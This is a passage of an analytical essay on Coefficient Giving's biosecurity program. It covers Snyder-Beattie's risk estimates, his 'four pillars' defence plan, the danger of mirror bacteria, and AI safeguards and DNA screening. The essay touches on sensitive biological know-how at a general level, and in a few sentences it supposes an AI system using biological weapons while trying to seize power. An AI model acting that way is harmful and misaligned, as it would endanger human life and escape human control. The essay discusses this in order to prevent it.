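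Almost all of his 1 to 3% must therefore come from technology, which has no such track record. He points to the Soviet weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of scientists in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and notes that the tools have improved over the forty years since. He also attributes about 0.25 percentage points to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognize.

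Other people's estimates are mostly lower. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that some researchers put the chance of extinction within a century between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so his lowest figure is at the top of their range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI-enabled biorisk memo* covers a much milder event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities.

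Those forecasts were for a single year, 2028, but extending them over 50 years gives a rough check on Snyder-Beattie's estimate. At 0.3% a year, one would expect 0.15 such epidemics in that time, so for him to be right, between 1 in 15 and 1 in 5 of them would have to threaten human survival, which seems too many. At 1.5% a year, the share falls to between 1 in 75 and 1 in 25, which is easier to believe. His estimate is thus much more plausible if AI makes attacks considerably easier, and people disagree about whether it will. Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and came away thinking that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may do little to change this in the near term. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the disagreement to limited evidence, since no attack on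 the feared scale has happened.

Snyder-Beattie has since become less worried that a biological threat would kill everyone directly, which he called unlikely in a 2026 essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*. He now thinks most of the risk is indirect: a pandemic might leave too few people to rebuild industrial civilization, or an AI system might use biological weapons while trying to seize power. This complicates his comparison of biological risk with AI risk, because the AI scenario counts toward both.

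### Finding people to run projects

Snyder-Beattie says his team makes very few grants by reading applications. He compares the job to headhunting or venture capital. A grantmaker does perhaps the first 5% of a project to understand what it involves, meets the people in the field, and then recruits someone good to do the rest. About half his team have biology backgrounds. When he offers someone a role, they often ask who would do it if they refused, and are surprised to hear that there is nobody else.

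Snyder-Beattie had for some time been publishing lists of work he wanted done. In their 2022 list, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, he and Alley thought most of the projects could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than 1% in relative terms. If the risk is 1 to 3%, a 1% cut lowers it by 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points. Multiplied by 8.3 billion people, that is about 0.8 to 2.5 million expected lives, which explains why he is willing to fund things that sound odd. But both the starting risk and the 1% cut are guesses. In a later list, *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, one of his colleagues asks for people to "own" projects such as stockpiling masks and designing homemade clean rooms.

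This method makes sense where a field is so small that nobody has proposed the project the funder wants, but it depends heavily on whom the staff know. When Snyder-Beattie described the new mask organization in the interview, 80,000 Hours had to disclose that the organization's interim head sat on the 80,000 Hours board. The program still takes applications, which bring in people the staff don't know. It offers scholarships and career-transition grants, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a call for biosecurity proposals that began with a form of no more than 500 words.

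### The four pillars

His most ambitious project is a plan for surviving a biological catastrophe if prevention fails. He first described it publicly in the 2025 interview and published it that October as *The Four Pillars*, under his initials, ASB.

Snyder-Beattie plans around what all dangerous pathogens have in common. A pathogen has to get into a human body to infect it, and there are only a few ways in. The lungs are the hardest to protect, because people can boil water and wash their hands but have to keep breathing. The more obvious approach is to list the dangerous families of viruses and bacteria, rank them, and develop a drug or vaccine for each. He thinks this is reasonable for natural diseases but hopeless against a determined attacker, who can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list or modify one that is. Until recently, for example, hardly anyone would have listed mirror bacteria.

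He also considered threats to crops and the environment, but he attributes more than 95% of the risk to pathogens that infect people, partly because a colleague's study found that the United States could feed itself even without crops.

| Pillar | Goal | His cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most critical workers have a good respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million people in the US |
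| Biohardening | Ordinary people can make a building safe within two weeks | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Authorities recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it | Under $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | Researchers develop a drug or vaccine once they know the threat | None given |

He thought the first three might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. They are meant to keep power stations, water plants and laboratories running until the fourth can end the emergency.

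Snyder-Beattie favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A good one has a protection factor of 100, meaning it filters out 99% of the particles in the air. If it has no exhalation valve, it also filters what the wearer breathes out. When an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, 1/100 of the particles get out and 1/100 of those get in, so the combined protection factor is 10,000. He believes this would stop even measles.

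The calculation is correct, but it assumes that both masks fit well and are worn constantly. If leaks reduce each mask's protection factor to 10, the combined factor is only 100. Taking a mask off briefly also greatly reduces protection. If a worker spends eight hours in contaminated air and removes the mask for 1% of that time, about five minutes, the worker inhales as much of the pathogen in those five minutes as in the rest of the shift, and the worker's own protection factor falls from 100 to about 50. And if the pathogen is in the environment, as mirror bacteria might be, the calculation can't include a second mask.

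The price also has to come down. His plan budgets under $500 million for 30 million respirators, or less than $17 each, but it also lists them at $20 to $80, which would make the total $600 million to $2.4 billion. He is reasonably confident that a dedicated effort could get the price down to $10 by using cheaper silicone and a simpler design. At that price, a mask with a shelf life of 20 years would cost 50 cents a year. Even at current prices this would be a small purchase for the US government, so the discount matters mainly if philanthropists have to pay. He overstated his case when he said that $50 million would mean no more pandemics in Norway. It would buy nearly every Norwegian a $10 mask, but that wouldn't necessarily prevent a pandemic.

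**Buildings.** People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. With an ordinary contagious virus they can do this at home, away from others, so the hard case is a pathogen that persists in soil or dust. One option is to fill rooms with an invisible vapor of triethylene glycol, which the natural gas industry already uses in large quantities. Experiments in the 1940s found that glycol vapors cut airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, because air moves in and out. His goal is a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so buildings would also need filters, with fans pushing clean air in so that dirty air can't enter through the cracks. He estimates that about 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough for this, and thinks people might make filters out of household insulation. The plan is still theoretical, and at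 the time of the interview nobody was working on it full time.

Hospitals notice a disease once people become ill, so they could miss one that spreads silently for years, as HIV did. The Nucleic Acid Observatory looks for unfamiliar pathogens at more than 20 US wastewater sites using metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample.

Snyder-Beattie's target is to detect a pathogen when 0.1% of people have caught it. If cases double every three days, that leaves about 27 days before half the population is infected. The warning would be slightly longer in practice, because an epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. But the observatory expected to reach only 1% by the end of 2025, which would leave about 17 days under the same assumptions. Getting from 1% to 0.1% could mean sequencing roughly ten times as much material. Even at 0.1%, more than 8 million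 people worldwide would already have been infected, and Snyder-Beattie agrees that this method is unlikely to contain an outbreak.

**Medicine.** A month is much too short to develop a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and the international goal for next time is 100 days, but the omicron variant infected about 80% of people in China in six weeks. Some threats might also resist vaccines entirely. Snyder-Beattie is still hopeful in the long run because of what he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself has to take in nutrients and run delicate molecular machinery, so some molecule should always be able to jam it, much as antibiotics do to bacteria. He admits that this is speculative, and that no one is currently close to being able to find such a molecule and make enough of it quickly.

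### Objections to the plan

Wiblin pointed out that masks did not stop COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie replied that there were too few good masks, and that COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill millions but not deadly enough to make people do whatever it took to stop it. He noted that countries contained SARS, a related virus that killed a much larger share of the people it infected. He thinks people would wear their masks properly if infection meant near-certain death.

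This is fairly convincing for a disease that kills quickly and visibly, but much less so for the silent pathogen that Snyder-Beattie built the detection pillar around. People would have to put on masks while almost everyone still felt well, because scientists said they had found something in the sewage. Comfort is also a problem. Healthcare workers dislike elastomeric respirators because they muffle speech, look frightening and collect moisture inside, and because beards break the seal. When he gave the interview, Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try.

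Another objection is that attack is far cheaper than defense. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its population. Researchers later recreated horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie accepts that this is a ratio of 10,000 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 if other expenses raise an attacker's total cost tenfold. He can't think of another area of national security that is so lopsided.

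He answers that cost is only one kind of advantage. For a long time, defenders could not protect a city from nuclear weapons however much they spent. Biology is different, he argues, because walls and good filters stop microbes, and heat, ultraviolet light and simple chemicals destroy them. An attacker might be able to kill one person in a sealed box, but a defender can put walls between that person and everyone else. A stockpile of masks still costs the defender 5,000 times what the attacker spends ($500 million against $100,000), but the defender pays only once. Each new virus may need a new vaccine, while the same mask works against all of them.

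Jeff Kaufman, who works on the Nucleic Acid Observatory, makes a more practical criticism in *Everyday Clean Air* (2025), though he doesn't mention the four pillars. He argues that equipment kept only for emergencies will be expensive and badly designed, because products improve through use. He adds that people will hesitate to use something unfamiliar, and that funders will be able to afford only enough for the most critical places. He would rather put air purifiers and far-UVC lamps into ordinary rooms now, justified by everyday benefits such as fewer infections.

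Kaufman is probably right about buildings, where Snyder-Beattie's improvised filters are the least tested part of the plan. Snyder-Beattie also wants far-UVC in the long run, but he doesn't think it could be everywhere within two years. Everyday use also doesn't help much with respirators, because few people would wear them by choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* offers a partial solution for workplaces, in which the government would require organizations that receive federal emergency funding to have at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee. Workers could then at least train with them.

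Snyder-Beattie acknowledges other weaknesses. The plan assumes that someone stops the attacker after the first release, and it would probably fail if the biological attack came with a nuclear war, which would destroy the infrastructure the masks are meant to keep running. An AI system using biological weapons might also launch cyberattacks or send drones. Some people argue that a friendly AI would solve the problem before then. He replies that designing a pathogen is mostly a matter of information, while defense requires manufacturing millions of physical things, which AI will speed up less. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) make the same argument and use the four pillars as one of the models for their own plan. If they are right, that is a reason to build the stockpiles early, but the improvised parts might still not work.

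### Most of the money still goes to prevention

Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A". In 2025 he said it took most of his budget, and mentioned DNA synthesis screening and safeguards on AI models.

The published grants are consistent with this. Of the $32 million granted from roughly 2023 to 2025, about $9.4 million, or 29%, went to detection, antivirals, far-UVC and Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on masks and clean air. The remainder did not all go to prevention, because policy organizations work on both prevention and defense, and SecureBio, which received $4 million in general support, runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a detection project.

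What he tries to prevent also depends on who he thinks is likely to cause a catastrophe. Leaving aside AI systems that act on their own, he attributes about 80% of the risk to terrorists and other non-state groups, 15% to governments and 5% to well-meaning scientists, though he warns against taking the numbers too literally. Those estimates are a reason to concentrate on keeping dangerous tools away from people with few resources. NTI's work on persuading states not to build weapons would be a lower priority, although he has continued to fund it. He did not promise that prevention would always get the larger share of funding, since a stockpile of respirators could cost far more than the program has spent on them so far, and he hoped other philanthropists would help pay for it.

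## Later staff and their work on mirror bacteria and AI

Snyder-Beattie still leads the biosecurity program, now as managing director, so later staff joined him rather than replacing him. Kaufman (2026), in *Transcript*, mentioned in passing on 20 November 2026 that Snyder-Beattie "still leads" it. The person he reports to changed in mid-2024, when Emily Oehlsen, now Coefficient Giving's president, took over responsibility for biosecurity, according to chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

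### The current team

Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that the organization invests heavily in expert grantmakers and trusts their judgment, so staff have a lot of room to set priorities. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists eleven people on the team. Public sources give the backgrounds of most of them but not which grants they shaped.

The main exception is James Wagstaff, a senior program officer with a doctorate in structural biology, who did more than anyone else on the team to make mirror bacteria a priority. Chris Bakerlee, an associate program officer, announced the program's call for proposals under the username cwbakerlee in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (2026). He has a doctorate in evolutionary genetics and, according to Coefficient Giving's *Chris Bakerlee*, went through the Johns Hopkins fellowship that Yassif and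 Snyder-Beattie also attended. The program funds that fellowship and has drawn at least three of its grantmakers from it.

Christian Ruhl managed the global catastrophic risks fund at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, until he moved to Coefficient Giving in June 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl*. Coefficient Giving's *Aman Patel* dates Patel's arrival to March 2026 and gives his previous employer as Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit grantee that works on masks and clean air. Patel also mentors in physical biodefense at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Aman Patel*.

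Adin Richards has a clearer link to the four pillars plan. His research on feeding people without outdoor farming covers algae grown in tanks and bacteria that feed on methane. Building the equipment would take so long that countries would need larger food reserves first. The program has also paid for outside work on the subject, including $30,000 to the company Synonym Bio, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. Damon Binder, the team's senior researcher, and Conor McGurk, its chief of staff, also contributed to the thinking behind its current projects, but there is no public account of which ideas were theirs. It is also hard to tell from McGurk's title how much he influenced grants.

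### How mirror bacteria became a priority

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of protein. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of these molecules, and some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror bacterium. The US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million toward the idea.

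Scientists became alarmed when they considered how immune systems would respond to mirror bacteria. The body recognizes invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or be unable to break it down. Many animal species have similar defenses, as do plants, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect much of the living world, persist in soil and dust, and be carried to people by the wind.

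Most food would have the wrong shape for mirror bacteria, but Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that blood contains enough nutrients with no left or right form for them to grow. He does not expect them to crowd out ordinary bacteria in the soil, where they would have little to eat and could not pick up useful genes from other bacteria. But traces of them almost everywhere could leave people living as if they had no immune system. Antibiotics would be a poor solution, since people would need them every day for life. All US production, including what farms use, would cover only about a tenth of the population.

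These are predictions, because nobody has made mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie estimated that a release would have a more than 10% chance of being catastrophic, but not necessarily more than 80%.

In December 2024, more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 300-page technical report. Some of the scientists who turned against mirror bacteria had wanted to build them. James Wagstaff, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2022, left in 2024 to set up and lead the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which worked with the scientists and still organizes discussions of the risk. He returned to the program in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's page about him. The fund is a grantee, so he has worked for both the funder and the recipient of the same grants, much as Yassif did with NTI.

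His work helped change the kind of disaster the program prepares for. Lempel and Yassif had mainly pictured a disease that passes from person to person, which isolation and masks can interrupt. Mirror bacteria would not need people to spread, so the team now also wants homemade clean rooms, food reserves and laws against building the bacteria. It is harder to say how much Wagstaff did to change the scientists' minds. Berger credits the fund with drawing attention to the danger, but he was praising his own organization's grantee, and Snyder-Beattie gives most of the credit to the scientists.

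Going public was the kind of risk that had worried Zabel, because a warning to scientists also reaches anyone who might want such a weapon. It was probably the right choice. Scientists could not agree to avoid a danger they had never heard of. Some of them also estimate that building a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million, far more than the roughly $3 million a year that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, spent on chemical and biological weapons.

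### What the agreement achieved, and where research should stop

Snyder-Beattie thinks a near-consensus among scientists against building mirror bacteria has cut the risk by a factor of two to four. He had put the chance that they would cause human extinction at 1 to 2%, and now puts it at perhaps 0.25%. His estimates imply a range from 0.25% (a fourfold cut from 1%) to 1% (a twofold cut from 2%), so his new figure is at the most optimistic end.

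If he is roughly right, this is the program's greatest success. By his numbers, the risk fell by at least half a percentage point, from 1% to 0.5%, which is at least a sixth of his estimate of all biological extinction risk. But his starting figure may be too high. If a release had at most an 80% chance of causing extinction, a 1% risk of extinction requires at least a 1 in 80 chance that someone would build and release mirror bacteria. That is a high probability for a project that costs $500 million, needs exceptional scientists and would endanger whoever carried it out.

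The agreement also covers only the finished organism, and scientists still disagree about how close to it research should be allowed to get. Most mirror proteins are harmless, and some could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell, would not be dangerous by itself, but Wiblin pointed out that it would leave less work for someone reckless enough to make the organism. Snyder-Beattie thinks that making a mirror ribosome, or a complete set of a bacterium's proteins in mirror form, might go too far. He leaves the exact limit to the scientists, whose discussions his program supports.

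The disagreement depends on how hard the last steps would be. If they would still take years of expert work, researchers can safely go quite far. Snyder-Beattie's worst fear is that everyone obeys the rule, laboratories still end up with all the parts, and AI systems later explain how to assemble them. Waiting for proof either way would be a mistake, because a government can relax a strict limit later but cannot make people forget how to build something.

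An early limit is therefore the safer choice, even if it delays some useful drugs. Voluntary agreement may not be enough to maintain it. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a member of Snyder-Beattie's team cites He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who broke a similar norm in 2018 by editing the genes of human embryos that became babies. The author wants binding restrictions on mirror cells and the most dangerous steps toward them by the end of 2028, and estimates that only about 10 people work on the problem full time.

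### How AI entered the program's reasoning

Lempel's team treated AI and biosecurity as separate causes. The current team sees two ways AI could make a biological catastrophe more likely. A model might give malicious people expert help that once required a large state program, or an AI system, which can't be infected, might itself use a biological weapon. The stated aim of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) is to keep such weapons from "terrorists, states, or AI agents."

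Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up weapons development would justify a sprint to build defenses.

One of the two main kinds of prevention the program funds is safeguards on AI models. These include filters that detect dangerous requests and checks on who gets access to the most capable systems. They work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so Coefficient Giving also wants research on how quickly such models are catching up with the most capable systems.

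DNA synthesis screening works at a later stage, when companies that make DNA to order check what each customer wants and who the customer is. Snyder-Beattie argues that even someone with good instructions still has to obtain physical materials. Screening could therefore stop a person or an AI system regardless of which model they used, but only if every supplier does it well. The program funds work to improve screening methods and to require screening by law.

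Coefficient Giving's AI program provides some of the money for work on AI and biology. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts performs on SecureBio's virology test. Earlier comparisons used virologists working alone, and a team is a tougher standard for a model to beat.

Models have kept improving on such tests. Scharfman and Strahle reported in October 2026 that AI models outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, citing SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Troubleshooting is part of laboratory skill, but success at it does not show that a model can guide someone through months of practical work. Coefficient Giving wants to fund studies of whether models can provide that help, including whether they help experts as well as beginners. It wants the tests to be credible enough that a bad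 result would "unambiguously prompt action."

### The 2026 call and the ten projects

The call for proposals opened on 1 April and closed on 11 May 2026. It covered masks and clean air, safeguards on technology, policy, and field-building. Coefficient Giving warned applicants that it was much less likely to fund work on detection by metagenomic sequencing, far-UVC or new medicines, which it placed outside its core priorities. The open call was therefore narrower than Snyder-Beattie's plan, which includes detection and medicine among its four pillars.

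The list of ten projects is more specific. Its author is probably Bakerlee, who posted the call on the same forum, though the ideas draw heavily on the rest of the team. Each project has a target and a deadline:

| Project | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mask stockpiles | Six months' supply for critical workers in three countries | End of 2027 |
| Testing safeguards | A permanent team that probes DNA suppliers and AI companies for weaknesses | Mid-2027 |
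| AI demonstrations | Briefings for US officials and at least five other governments | Mid-2027 |
| Mirror-life policy | Binding restrictions wherever scientists could build it | End of 2028 |
| Homemade clean rooms | 1,000 times fewer particles for a week | End of 2027 |
| Homemade respirators | 1,000 times fewer particles for four hours | End of 2027 |
| Particle sensors | A design that can verify a 1,000-fold reduction | End of 2027 |
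| Food reserves | 25% more in three major industrial economies | End of 2027 |
| Public awareness | Three full-time journalists and ten regular newsletters | End of 2027 |
| Recruiting leaders | Someone responsible for every project | End of 2026 |

Several of these deadlines look unrealistic. Governments control most food reserves, and a small group would struggle to persuade three governments to add a quarter to theirs by the deadline. Early tests of the clean rooms, using tape and towels, cut particles by a factor of about 30, which is far short of the target. But publishing a list can lead people to take on the projects in it. Kaufman first read about an early-warning center in Snyder-Beattie and Alley's 2022 list, thought someone should build one, and now leads SecureBio's detection work.

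### What faster spending risks

When it opened the call, Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026, and it has already passed that. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the program's grants at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The program's page gives a total of just over $260 million since the program began, which may include some of the 2026 money.

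The argument for speed is that organizations need time to hire and grow, so money now is worth more than the same money in two years. That argument is stronger if AI is raising the risk quickly. But the field has few people to spend the money. The ten-project list's author counts about 160 people worldwide who work full time on biological threats to human survival, and $150 million is more than $900,000 for each of them. Much of the money could go to stockpiles without requiring many extra staff, but research and policy groups can't grow that fast without hiring less carefully.

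Coefficient Giving is also checking grants less. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the organization approved $10 million for an AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick decisions are sensible for familiar grantees with good records, but riskier for new organizations that the program's own staff helped to create, because staff may be judging their own ideas.

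Outsiders can also check less of the program's spending. The published list of biosecurity grants from roughly 2023 to 2025 comes to about $32 million, but the program gave $95 million in 2024 and 2025 alone. At least two-thirds of that money is missing from the list, so the list is a weak test of Snyder-Beattie's statement that most of his budget went to prevention. Berger explained that the grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the organization's funds in 2024, so they probably account for only part of the gap.

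The greater danger is that one funder's mistakes become the whole field's mistakes. The program funds many of the leading groups, hires from them and supplies ideas to newcomers. The organizers of a new training program acknowledge in *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* that their reasoning draws particularly on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger praised Snyder-Beattie for taking responsibility for the whole problem but warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors." Groups that depend on the program as much as the Johns Hopkins center came to are unlikely to tell it that the four pillars are wrong.

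The program would benefit from more donors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had supplied most of the $7 billion the organization had given away, and that it was a favorite of executives at the AI company Anthropic. Donations from AI companies' staff would make the program less dependent on one couple, but some of the people funding tests of AI models would have made their fortunes from those models.

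To address a related conflict of interest in its own investments, Coefficient Giving will donate to a malaria charity any shares it receives from backing for-profit AI and biosecurity companies (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The rule does not cover shares that its donors own.
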